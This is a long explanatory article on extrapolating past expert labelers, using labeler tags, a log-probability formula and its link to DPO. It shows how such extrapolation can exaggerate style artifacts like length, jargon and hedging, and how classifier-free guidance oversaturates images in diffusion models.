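# When extrapolating from novices to experts exaggerates style instead of correctness

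## What it means to go past the best labeler

Many machine learning systems learn from examples labeled by people, such as a doctor who grades a photograph of a retina, a crowdworker who marks a comment as toxic, or a specialist who writes out the answer to a question. These people differ in skill, and even the best of them make mistakes. Extrapolation from novices to experts is a proposed way to build a model that outperforms the best of them. It finds the difference between the answers of a less skilled source (the novice) and a more skilled one (the expert), then moves the model beyond the expert in the same direction. The novice and expert can be people, two models, or two settings of a single model.

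If moving from novice to expert makes answers correct more often, then moving further might make them correct more often still, including on questions that no available expert can check. But experts' answers also differ from novices' in ways unrelated to correctness. They may be longer, use more jargon, or hedge more. Features that mark an answer as an expert's without making it correct are artifacts. A procedure that enlarges the whole difference between novices' and experts' answers enlarges the artifacts too.

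### When averaging is enough

A model can sometimes be more accurate than its labelers without any extrapolation. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) took a standard collection of handwritten digits and changed each training label, with probability one half, to a random wrong digit. A small neural network trained on these labels misread 2.29% of new digits, compared with 1.01% when all the labels were right. With 80% of the labels wrong, it still misread only 8.23%. The random mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits while the correct labels all agree, so the network learns the correct labels.

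Something similar can happen in chess. *Transcendence* (2024) tested whether models trained only on games by players below a rating cap could outplay those players. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), they can if they pick their most probable moves more often than they otherwise would.

Averaging labelers' opinions doesn't correct mistakes they share. If every doctor in the pool overlooks the same kind of lesion, the average will overlook it too. Extrapolation is meant to correct these shared mistakes. It assumes that novices make the same mistakes as experts, only more often, so that the direction from novice to expert leads away from them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) make this assumption about image generators in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. They expect a weaker version of a model to go wrong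 in the same places as the stronger one, but worse. When they deliberately damaged the two models in different ways, extrapolation gave no benefit.

### Labeler tags

A model can contrast experts with novices only if its training data identifies who gave each answer. A labeler tag is a marker that records this. *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (2012) already treats a labeler's identity as information a learning algorithm can use alongside the label.

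Guan and colleagues built a system around it using 126,522 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded on a five-point scale for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor regrading an image matched their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Guan and colleagues gave their network a separate output for each of the 30 most active doctors, plus one for all the rest combined, and trained each output to predict the grades of its doctor or group. The usual approach would train one network on the average opinion.

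For a new image, the network predicts the opinions of 31 doctors. Taking a plain average of these predictions cut the error rate from 23.83% to 21.86%, and using learned weights, which can count the better doctors for more, cut it to 20.58%. The method requires every weight to be positive, so an unreliable doctor's opinion can count for very little but can't count as evidence against an answer. Extrapolation allows this by giving the novice's opinion a negative weight.

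Newer systems often put the tag in the model's input, where a user can set it by hand. Chess is the clearest example because every player has a numerical rating, called Elo. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model, Allie, on 91 million online games, each prefixed with the two players' ratings. During play, the user sets the rating, and Allie predicts the moves of someone at that level. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied a similar model, Maia-2, on positions where it blunders with a low tag and finds the best move with a high one. With the weights and positions unchanged, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time with tags below 1200 and 89.4% of the time with tags from 1800 to 1999. They selected the positions because they show this switch, so the size of the jump is weak evidence about chess positions in general.

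Setting the tag to "expert" makes the model imitate an expert, but the imitation can be weaker than the expert. With its tag fixed at 2500, and always playing its most probable move, Allie performed at a level of only 2260 against opponents rated about 2500. It matched them only after Zhang and colleagues added search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. "Past the expert" can therefore mean past the model's imitation or past the actual person, and the two are easy to confuse. Extrapolation starts from the imitation, so part of its effect may only close the gap between the imitation and the person.

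### The extrapolation formula

Write p_expert for the probability that the model gives to an answer when its tag says "expert", and p_novice for the probability when the tag says "novice". The extrapolated model p_w is then, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

log p_w = log p_expert + (w − 1)(log p_expert − log p_novice)

The difference in the second bracket is the gap, and w is the extrapolation strength. The formula gives the novice when w = 0 and gives the expert when w = 1. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, and values above 1 go past the expert. At w = 2, the formula equals twice the expert's log-probability minus the novice's.

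Suppose a classifier has to determine whether the expert or the novice wrote an answer, with both equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the expert are p_expert divided by p_novice, and the gap is the logarithm of those odds. So the formula starts from what the expert would answer and adds a bonus for every answer that the classifier would confidently attribute to the expert. Karras and colleagues give the same interpretation for images, using a "hypothetical classifier" that doesn't need to be trained because the two models already imply it.

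They caution that when an image generator applies the correction at each of many small steps, the finished images do not follow p_w exactly. The same is true of text from a language model that applies it one word at a time. The correction does shift the output, but p_w describes the direction of that shift better than the exact result.

### Recognisably expert is not the same as correct

The formula rewards answers for being recognisably expert. It has no term for correctness, so it can exaggerate expert style without making answers more correct.

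Suppose a question has three possible answers: a correct one in plain words, a wrong one in plain words, and a wrong one full of jargon. Experts mostly give the correct answer, while novices mostly give the plain wrong one and almost never the one full of jargon.

| Answer | Novice (w = 0) | Expert (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30% | 60% | 37% | 11% |
| Wrong, jargon | 2% | 20% | 61% | 89% |
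| Wrong, plain | 68% | 20% | 2% | under 1% |

The novices' most common mistake disappears, as hoped. But the correct answer is only twice as common among experts as among novices, while the jargon-laden mistake is ten times as common, so jargon is better evidence of an expert author. At w = 2, which is as far past the experts as the experts are from the novices, the model is more likely to give the jargon-laden mistake than the correct answer, and accuracy loses most of what it gained between novice and expert.

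In another version of the example, the novices give the jargon-laden answer 20% of the time, as often as the experts do, and the plain wrong answer 50% of the time. Jargon then doesn't help the classifier distinguish experts from novices, and at w = 2 the probability of the correct answer rises from 60% to 81%. The experts' answers are the same in both versions, so whether the push helps depends on what else, besides correctness, separates the experts from the novices.

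The subtraction also works inside the model. Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer; one can record them under the expert tag and under the novice tag, subtract, and add a multiple of the difference back while the model runs. Or one can train an expert model and a novice model from the same starting point and extrapolate their weights, the fixed numbers that training adjusts:

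weights_w = weights_novice + w (weights_expert − weights_novice)

A network's output is not a linear function of its activations or weights, so the classifier interpretation is only a rough guide when the subtraction is applied to them. Still, there is no obvious reason why subtracting activations or weights would separate knowledge from style any better than subtracting probabilities does.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

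Most language models learn the contrast between better and worse answers from preference pairs instead. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People may read both answers and pick one, or developers may always mark the answer from the stronger source as chosen, without reading either.

A reward model learns from such pairs to score any answer. Training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. In the standard set-up, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is the chosen one. Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

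Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and a smaller β allows larger changes.

These methods are closer to the extrapolation formula than they look. Suppose the expert wrote every chosen answer and the novice wrote every rejected one. A reward model trained on these pairs has to distinguish the expert's answers from the novice's. The ideal score for doing so is log p_expert − log p_novice, up to a constant, which is the same gap the extrapolation formula uses. For DPO on the same pairs, with the expert as the reference, the theoretical optimum is the extrapolated model with w = 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1,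 a common choice, w is 11. Real training runs are finite and may end far from that optimum, but the training signal pushes the model toward it.

A reward model trained on pairs that people have judged on their merits learns what the judges liked. That includes correctness, as far as they could recognise it, and anything else that swayed them.

### Whether anyone has tested this directly

The direct test would be to take many answers from human labelers of known and unequal skill, train one model on all the answers, tagged by labeler, sample with w above 1, and check whether its outputs are correct. A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind.

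*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) is one of several papers that come close to extrapolating from novices to experts. It fine-tuned language models on labels from real crowdworkers, using only each worker's identity, and learned a skill value for every worker. On three datasets with workers of very uneven skill, the method beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a uniform random guess, with more guessing for less skilled workers. The model's own prediction is therefore the label that an imaginary, perfectly reliable worker would give. In that sense the method aims past the best labeler, although it never subtracts a novice from an expert.

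It also leaves out the hard part of the problem. If novices differ from experts only by guessing at random more often, the answers most typical of experts are also the ones most likely to be right, and extrapolation would be safe. The labels are also single letters that stand for a category or a multiple-choice option, so they can't vary in wordiness. Ghiasvand and colleagues also mention an earlier method, jury learning, which lets the user choose a panel of annotators when the model is used, but choosing a panel mixes labelers rather than extrapolating from them.

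Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by watching demonstrations, also comes close to this problem without addressing it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's overall skill and the quality of individual actions. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports two methods that outdo the best demonstrations at balancing a pole on a moving cart, even when the demonstrations get worse. However, that task has an objective score and no style to exaggerate.

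Maia-3, a chess model that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained on human games in *Chessformer*, may be the closest thing to a ready-made test. It represents a player's rating with a tag, which is a point on a straight line between two learned vectors, a weak one at 0 and a strong one at 5000. The strongest humans reach only about 3000, but the formula allows higher tags. If 1000 is the novice and 2500 the expert, a tag of 4000 corresponds to w = 2, applied to the tag itself and not to the move probabilities. However, the main text of *Chessformer* reports no play with tags above human level. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) moved the tag along this line to see how the model's internal computation changes, but stopped at 2500.

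Even a direct test could mislead if its data were too clean. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets overstate how well methods can steer language models towards truthful answers on tasks beyond human ability, partly because those datasets often contain no feature that stands out more than truthfulness. They built datasets without this simplification and two others, and according to Anthropic's summary, no technique did reliably well on all three challenges. A test of extrapolation would likewise need data in which some artifact separates experts from novices more sharply than correctness does.

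Current evidence about going past w = 1 comes from analogues. Researchers have amplified the contrast between a better source and a worse one in image generators, language models and a chess model, usually for purposes other than beating human labelers.

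## What the gap between experts and novices contains

The jargon example covered a single question with three fixed answers. The gap in correctness varies from question to question, and people's answers differ in many ways besides jargon.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose experts are right 80% of the time on every question in a batch, and novices are right 60% of the time. Experts write 300 words on average and novices write 200. Within each group, long answers are right as often as short ones, so the formula acts on correctness and length separately.

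For correctness, apply the formula once to the right answer and once to the wrong one, then subtract. The unknown constant cancels, which leaves a rule for the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds at w = expert log-odds + (w − 1)(expert log-odds − novice log-odds)

The experts' odds are 4 to 1, with a natural logarithm of 1.386. The novices' odds are 1.5 to 1, with a logarithm of 0.405, so the gap is 0.981. At w = 3, the log-odds are 1.386 + 2 × 0.981 = 3.348, which is about 28 to 1, or 96.6% correct. This extrapolation removes five out of six of the experts' mistakes.

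Suppose both groups' word counts follow bell curves of the same width. Each unit of w then shifts the curve by 100 words without widening it, and the mean at w = 3 is 500 words.

This result depends on the two distributions having equal widths, as measured by their standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 100 words for experts but 90 for novices, the mean at w = 3 rises to 765 words. If the novices' figure is below about 82, the formula breaks down, because very long answers are then so rare among novices that each extra word is stronger evidence of an expert, and the formula gives more weight to longer answers without limit.

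Many users would accept 500 words in place of 300 if the answers were almost always right. But real gaps in correctness vary a great deal from question to question, while the example gives every question the same favourable gap. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, a survey of memory experts and lay people, compared how many in each group agreed with various statements. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (a complete split), a statement about repression scored 0.756 and one about police interviews scored 0.019.

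### Questions on which correctness does not rise

Experts and novices may share an error. If both groups are right 30% of the time because most of them learned from the same mistaken textbook, the gap in correctness is zero, and accuracy stays at 30% however large w is. The gap in length remains, so at w = 3 the model repeats the textbook's mistake in a 500-word answer.

Experts can also make mistakes that novices don't. They may have learned a theory that later turns out to be false, while novices who never learned it just guess. If experts are right 40% of the time and novices 50%, extrapolating from novices to experts lowers accuracy, which falls to 22.9% at w = 3.

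On easy questions, extrapolation can add little accuracy. If novices are right 97% of the time and experts 99%, accuracy at w = 3 is 99.9%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but answers can keep getting longer until they reach the model's length limit, so each increase in w adds less accuracy for the same number of extra words.

| Kind of question | Novice (w = 0) | Expert (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
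| Experts do better | 60% | 80% | 91.4% | 96.6% |
| Shared error | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert-only error | 50% | 40% | 30.8% | 22.9% |
| Near the ceiling | 97% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Mean length, all kinds | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words | 500 words |

On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of question, novices would average 59% and experts 62%. At w = 3 the average is still 62%, because a 17-point gain on questions where experts do better cancels a 17-point loss on questions where they make an error of their own. At w = 10 the average is 58%, below the novice average, and the answers average 1,200 words.

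### Why a correlation can stop at the expert's level

Length and accuracy rise together in this mixture up to w = 1, so comparing only the novices and experts would show that longer answers go with higher accuracy. Beyond w = 1, length keeps rising at the same rate, but accuracy does not.

A correlation measured on people covers only the range those people span. Within that range, length may correlate with correctness because knowledge produces both. Someone who knows four relevant facts needs more words than someone who knows one. The formula makes long answers more probable without adding facts, so a model with four relevant facts to draw on has the same four whether it writes 300 words or 500.

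A forecasting tournament came close to testing this on people. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) analysed 69,263 written rationales from the tournament, which the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored. Participants estimated the probabilities of world events and were later scored against the outcomes. In the fourth year, untrained people working alone averaged 28.4 words per rationale and scored 0.07 standard deviations below the mean for accuracy. "Superforecasters", the top performers of earlier years, averaged 83.2 words and scored 0.39 standard deviations above the mean.

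The organisers also told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the tournament's reasoning guidelines, not on accuracy. Trained people working alone wrote 61.9 words under this rule and 45.9 without it, while their accuracy scores were 0.00 and 0.01. Those in teams wrote 73.2 words under the rule and 53.6 without it, with scores of 0.18 and 0.21. In a regression over all four years, the rule was associated with a small accuracy gain of 0.04 and about 21 extra words, while being a superforecaster was associated with a gain of 0.23 and about 26 extra words. So people can get much closer to the experts in the length of their rationales while barely improving in accuracy.

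Removing length from the gap could also remove useful reasoning. In a later tournament with 485 forecasters, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the word count of rationales and accuracy. Accuracy correlated more strongly with two habits of reasoning, looking at how often similar events had happened before (0.18) and weighing opposing views (0.20). But software scored these habits from the wording of the rationales, and both scores correlated with word count at above 0.70, so a direction that contains more useful reasoning will usually contain more words too.

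### Length and terminology

Better forecasters also write more in other forecasting data. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Explanations averaged 69.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the accurate group and 47.0 in the inaccurate group. The accurate group's writing was also harder to read.

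Zong and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their text, as the hypothetical classifier in the extrapolation formula does. The best were right about 70% of the time. In a simple classifier, "based on the" and "it seems unlikely" were among the strongest signs of a good forecaster, while "will continue to" and "it will be" counted against one. "Based on the" often introduces evidence, but extrapolating along this gap would make a model use the phrase more whether or not it had any.

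Medical diagnosis shows a different pattern. In *Expertise in clinical pathology*, Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) asked 13 medical students, 12 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 13 pathologists to diagnose the same seven microscope slides and explain their choices aloud. They counted various kinds of words in each group's speech and compared the counts with those expected if all three groups talked alike.

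| Kind of word | Students: used (expected) | Residents: used (expected) | Pathologists: used (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist terms for abnormalities, such as "infiltration" | 35 (66) | 96 (70) | 94 (90) |
| Reasoning words, such as "because" and "so" | 159 (97) | 63 (102) | 109 (132) |

If the students are treated as novices and the residents as experts, extrapolation predicts that people more skilled than the residents will use even more specialist terms. The pathologists, who are more skilled than the residents, used relatively fewer. The groups are small, and the students and residents skipped more of the explanations than the pathologists did, but this is a rare case in which the prediction could be checked against people more skilled than the "experts".

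The students' many reasoning words reflect longer chains of reasoning, which experts can skip. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* likewise reports that students recalled more from a case than experts did. But the amount people say doesn't fall steadily with training. In *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*, first-year medical students made fewer statements than either premedical students or residents. Whether extrapolation would lengthen answers therefore depends on the field and on which levels of training the novice and expert come from.

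Two texts can use different terminology even when their writers have the same knowledge. Medical experts write both versions of the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work with one version for professionals and another for the public. *Expertise Style Transfer* (Cao, Shui and colleagues, 2020) reports 24,153 distinct medical concepts in a large sample of the professional text and 15,060 in the public text. The average readability score, which corresponds roughly to years of schooling, was 14.6 for the professional text and 11.9 for the public text. Three doctors also picked out 675 pairs of passages, one from each version, that have the same meaning.

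Subtracting the consumer passages from the professional ones would give a direction made mostly of style, because the sources of both are equally expert. A model would mostly learn from this contrast how doctors write for other doctors. The direction would also include some substance, since professionals may read "About 1/1000" where the public reads "quite small".

Style may still be the part of expertise that outsiders notice most. In *Tell-Tale Words*, Toma and D'Angelo (2015) studied how lay readers judge the expertise behind online medical advice. Long words were the only cue that helped these readers distinguish doctors' messages from lay people's. Such readers could easily reward the long words themselves, a problem that also arises with reward models.

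### Paired answers from tutors

Extrapolation needs answers from novices and experts to the same questions, and mathematics tutoring can provide them. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 700 excerpts from online sessions in which a novice tutor responded to a young pupil's mistake. Experienced teachers then wrote their own responses to the same mistakes. When one pupil answered 11 for 15 − 6, the novice wrote only "That was a good effort." The expert's response showed how to count down six numbers from 15.

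Other teachers compared 40 of these pairs without knowing who had written which reply. They rated each pair from −2 (strong preference for the novice's reply) to 2 (strong preference for the expert's). The experts' average advantage was 1.19 for usefulness, 0.86 for care and 0.78 for sounding human. Usefulness, the most important of the three, has the largest gap, but the other two gaps are not much smaller.

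Part of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues built the dataset. They found mistakes by searching for the stock phrases, such as "Good try", that tutors on the platform used to flag them. Every novice reply therefore contains one of these phrases, while the experts could write what they liked. A model trained on the contrast could learn that stock phrases mark a novice, but that pattern comes from the search method and has little to do with teaching.

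In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to describe how expert teachers think. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics read the resulting guide, while another group read a guide based on interviews with expert teachers. Both groups then replied to pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 10.

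Readers of the model's guide closed 0.82 points more of the gap with experts in caring than readers of the interview-based guide did. The two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. One step in the model's guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of its readers' replies opened with praise such as "Great job", compared with around 40% for a guide that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations.

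The examples passed on more than tone. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the guide drawn from the conversations beat two sets of general tutoring tips on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but it had no advantage in caring. Cho and colleagues also checked the grades against those of experienced tutors and found a rank correlation of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so a real difference in usefulness would be easier to miss. Subtracting novices from experts would also cancel any praise that both groups give equally often, whereas a written guide can include it.

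### When hedging is part of being right

Hedging is harder to classify as style or correctness than length or jargon, because it can make an answer more accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An expert who writes "probably" on questions they are unsure of and leaves it out on ones they are sure of gives the reader information that a uniformly confident novice does not.

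Studies disagree on whether experts hedge more. On Good Judgment Open, Zong and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters made a larger share of uncertain statements than the least accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between tentative wording and accuracy in one tournament and a statistically insignificant 0.03 in the other. In the second tournament, training in probability made people more accurate and their wording less tentative. *A General Model of Conversational Dynamics and an Example Application* (2020) counted 5,794 hedging terms from clinicians and 3,805 from patients in conversations about serious illness. These raw totals don't show who hedged more per word, and giving a prognosis calls for more hedging than asking for one.

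The most informative result comes from comparing each person with themselves. Zong and colleagues also studied 19 financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings. They ranked each forecast by how its error compared with that analyst's usual error, then compared the 4,000 most accurate notes with the 4,000 least accurate. The more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements.

The two findings are compatible because skilled people may hedge more overall while each of them hedges less on the answers they get right. Zong and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it on the analysts. Those who hedged more tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.24. This is weak support, because there were only 19 analysts and the analysis didn't adjust for how hard their companies were to predict.

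If the explanation is right, the gap between experts and novices could mislead a model about when to hedge. Experts' hedging is useful because they hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong. A model that learned only that experts hedge more than novices would hedge safe and doubtful answers alike, so its hedges would no longer indicate which answers were doubtful.

Measuring the gap separately on each question doesn't prevent this. Suppose that on a question from the worked example, where experts are right 80% of the time, 30% of experts and 10% of novices write "probably", whether or not they are right. At w = 3, by the same arithmetic, 86% of answers contain "probably" and 96.6% are right. The model therefore hedges almost three times as often as the experts while making a sixth as many mistakes. The extra caution might do some good on a question with a shared error, where only 30%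 of answers are right.

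## How strong guidance oversaturates images

Image generators are the most widely used example of extrapolation past w = 1. Most text-to-image systems extrapolate by default because it makes pictures sharper and closer to what the user asked for. A large w also produces garish colours and harsh contrast, which engineers call oversaturation.

### How guidance works

Most of these systems are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, a neural network called the denoiser predicts the clean image behind the noisy one, and the program moves the noisy image part of the way towards that prediction. Developers train the denoiser on real images with added noise. Because training minimises the squared error, the ideal prediction is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one.

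The denoiser also receives a prompt, which may be a sentence or just a class label such as "malamute". Simply giving it a prompt tends to produce poor images that match the prompt only loosely. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed a one-line change to training that deletes the label from a random share of the examples, so that the same network can make predictions with or without a prompt. Deleting 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and deleting half worked worse. The method is called "classifier-free guidance" because an earlier method needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images.

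Each step of image generation then goes as follows:

1. Run the denoiser with the prompt to get a prediction, D_prompt.
2. Run it again on the same noisy image with the prompt left blank, to get D_blank.
3. Subtract D_blank from D_prompt to get the gap.
4. Use the extrapolated prediction D_w = D_blank + w (D_prompt − D_blank) to update the image.

The prompted prediction is the expert and the blank-prompt prediction is the novice. The prompt has no effect at w = 0 and its ordinary effect at w = 1, while values above 1 exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. Suppose brightness runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the denoiser predicts 0.3 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.2 without it. At w = 8, the extrapolated value is 0.2 + 8 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.0, so a slightly light pixel becomes pure white.

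### What changes as w grows

Ho and Salimans tested guidance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and scored the generated images with two metrics. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a separate image classifier labels each image with high confidence.

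Without guidance (w = 1), Ho and Salimans's generator for images of 128 by 128 pixels had an FID of 7.27 and an Inception score of 82. (They count w from zero, so the values here are one higher than theirs.) FID was best at w = 1.3, where it fell to 2.43, with an Inception score of 158. At w = 5, FID was 21.53, about three times its unguided value, and the Inception score was 421. The images had become easier to recognise but, as a group, less like real photographs. Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colours in their samples at w = 4.

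Strong guidance also makes images less varied, which worsens FID, so FID can't isolate the effect on colour. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) measured saturation directly in images generated for 1,000 captions. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, using only eight denoising steps. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption, and ImageReward scores its perceptual quality.

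| w | CLIP score (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.503 | 74.44 | 0.212 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.104 | 67.67 | 0.258 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.032 | 68.73 | 0.317 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.061 | 71.57 | 0.379 |
| 19 | 31.01 | −0.177 | 74.94 | 0.430 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.330 | 82.34 | 0.469 |

FID is best at w = 7, and the other two quality scores are best at w = 11. Saturation rises almost linearly across the whole range of w. Real photographs have a saturation of 0.33, so weakly guided images are paler than real ones. Extra colour therefore makes them more realistic at first and only later becomes an artifact. Someone who tested only values of w up to 11 could reasonably conclude that more colour goes with better images.

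### The part of the gap that adds colour

The difference between a prompted and an unprompted prediction tends to include some extra colour and contrast, whatever the prompt is about. This is partly because denoisers predict averages. Without a prompt, the denoiser averages over more possible images, and an average of many different images is closer to plain grey.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, found a way to separate this part of the gap. A predicted image is a long list of numbers, so one can treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The gap is another arrow in the same space. It splits into a parallel part, which points along the predicted image, and an orthogonal part, at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies every number in the image by the same factor.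 When it points the same way as the prediction, the result is:

D_prompt + (w − 1) G_parallel = [1 + (w − 1) × |G_parallel| / |D_prompt|] × D_prompt

Here G_parallel is the parallel part of the gap, the vertical bars give an arrow's length, and the bracket is the gain. If the parallel part is 5% as long as the prediction, the gain is 1.15 at w = 4 and 1.7 at w = 15. With mid-grey at zero, this makes light pixels lighter and dark pixels darker, like turning up the contrast on a screen, and it happens again at the next step. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, but Sadat and colleagues argue that the same intuition holds there.

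Guiding with only the parallel part made images more saturated and barely changed their quality. Using only the orthogonal part improved quality without oversaturating the images.

Their full method, adaptive projected guidance, removes the parallel part. It also caps the length of the gap at each step and subtracts a share of the gaps from earlier steps, so that the same push doesn't build up. With DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator, at w = 4, FID fell from 19.14 under ordinary guidance to 9.34, and recall, a measure of variety, rose from 0.35 to 0.56. With Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID improved only from 26.29 to 25.35.

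To test whether the halved FID came from removing the parallel part, Sadat and colleagues left out one component at a time, using another ImageNet generator, EDM2-S, at w = 4.

| Version | FID | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 10.42 | 0.46 |
| Full method | 6.49 | 0.33 |
| Full method, but keeping the parallel part | 6.63 | 0.37 |
| Full method, but without the cap | 7.93 | 0.34 |
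| Full method, but without subtracting earlier gaps | 6.85 | 0.33 |

Keeping the parallel part raises saturation more than leaving out either of the other two changes, as the theory predicts, but it hardly affects FID. The cap affects FID most. It shrinks the push wherever the gap is unusually large, so much of the improvement comes from extrapolating less.

The split also depends on how the image is represented. A denoiser can predict either the clean image or the noise in the noisy one, and the two predictions contain the same information. Sadat and colleagues found that splitting the gap relative to the predicted clean image clearly reduced saturation, while splitting it relative to the predicted noise gave almost the same results as ordinary guidance. How easily an artifact can be found and removed may therefore depend on how the answer is represented.

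An independent test found a smaller benefit. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, found that adaptive projected guidance lowered saturation from 0.39 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15. At w = 5, its FID was slightly worse than ordinary guidance's on both this model and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two papers report different saturation figures for ordinary guidance on the same model at the same w, so their measurements are not directly comparable. Still, the benefit seems to depend on the set-up and to be largest when guidance is strong.

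Song and Lai trace oversaturation to the low-frequency part of the image, its broad areas of colour and light. When they removed the fine detail during generation, the images were still oversaturated. Setting the low-frequency signal to zero in areas where it hardly changed from one step to the next reduced oversaturation, but doing so in fast-changing areas didn't. Their explanation is that small adjustments in a constant direction add up over many steps, while larger ones that change direction partly cancel out. This fits the gain equation, since multiplying an image by slightly more than one at every step is a small adjustment in a constant direction.

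In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the compressed images inside Stable Diffusion 3.5. As w increases, the vectors that represent these images get longer, and longer vectors decode into more saturated pictures. They propose rotating the prediction away from the blank-prompt one while limiting how much longer it can become. They report natural colours at strengths where ordinary guidance distorts them.

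### Why guidance overshoots

Guided images don't follow the extrapolated distribution p_w exactly. Guidance applies its correction at every noise level, which can exaggerate differences that p_w would not.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *What does guidance do?* (2024). Their data lie on a line, with one class spread over an interval to the left of zero and the other over an interval to the right. The intervals don't overlap, so every point on the right is certain to belong to the right-hand class. No point there is better evidence of the class than any other, so p_w is the same for every w from 1 upwards. Yet samples guided towards that class crowd towards the right edge of its interval, the edge farthest from the other class.

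This happens because guidance works on noisy data. Adding noise blurs the two intervals into each other, so a noisy point near the middle could have come from either class, while one far to the right almost certainly came from the right-hand class. Guidance pushes samples towards points whose class is more certain. Once the noise is gone, all the points on the right are equally certain to belong to the right-hand class, but the samples have already moved. In an image generator, the equivalent would be pictures of foxes that all look as unlike other animals as possible.

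The overshoot makes errors in the model more harmful. Chidambaram and colleagues found that a strongly guided sample swings out beyond the edge of the data and then comes back. Training provides few examples that far out, so the model's predictions there may be poor, and a wrong prediction can stop the sample from returning. However small the model's average error, they could construct a case in which a large enough w sends almost every sample outside the range of the data. For data like this, they recommend the largest w at which samples don't yet swing out and return.

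These results concern one-dimensional data, but images have thousands of dimensions. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the overshoot can disappear as the number of dimensions grows. They simulated two bell-shaped clusters with a perfect denoiser. In two dimensions, strong guidance pushed samples too far out and bunched them together, but the effect was almost absent in 200.

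They divide generation into two phases. In the first, the noisy sample could still end up in either cluster, and guidance moves it towards the right one faster. In the second, the sample clearly belongs to one cluster, so the predictions with and without the prompt agree. The gap between them is zero, so multiplying it by w has no effect. In high dimensions, all the details form during the second phase, which guidance doesn't affect.

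But real generators do oversaturate images, so they must differ from this ideal case. Their predictions contain errors, and real categories overlap much more than two well-separated clusters do. The result of Pavasovic and colleagues therefore makes imperfect models a more likely cause than the geometry of guidance alone, although it doesn't settle how much each contributes.

Jiang and Ma derived an exact formula for what guidance produces when the denoiser is perfect and the steps add no fresh noise. It is p_w multiplied by a penalty:

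final distribution ∝ p_w × exp(−½ w (w − 1) × total disagreement)

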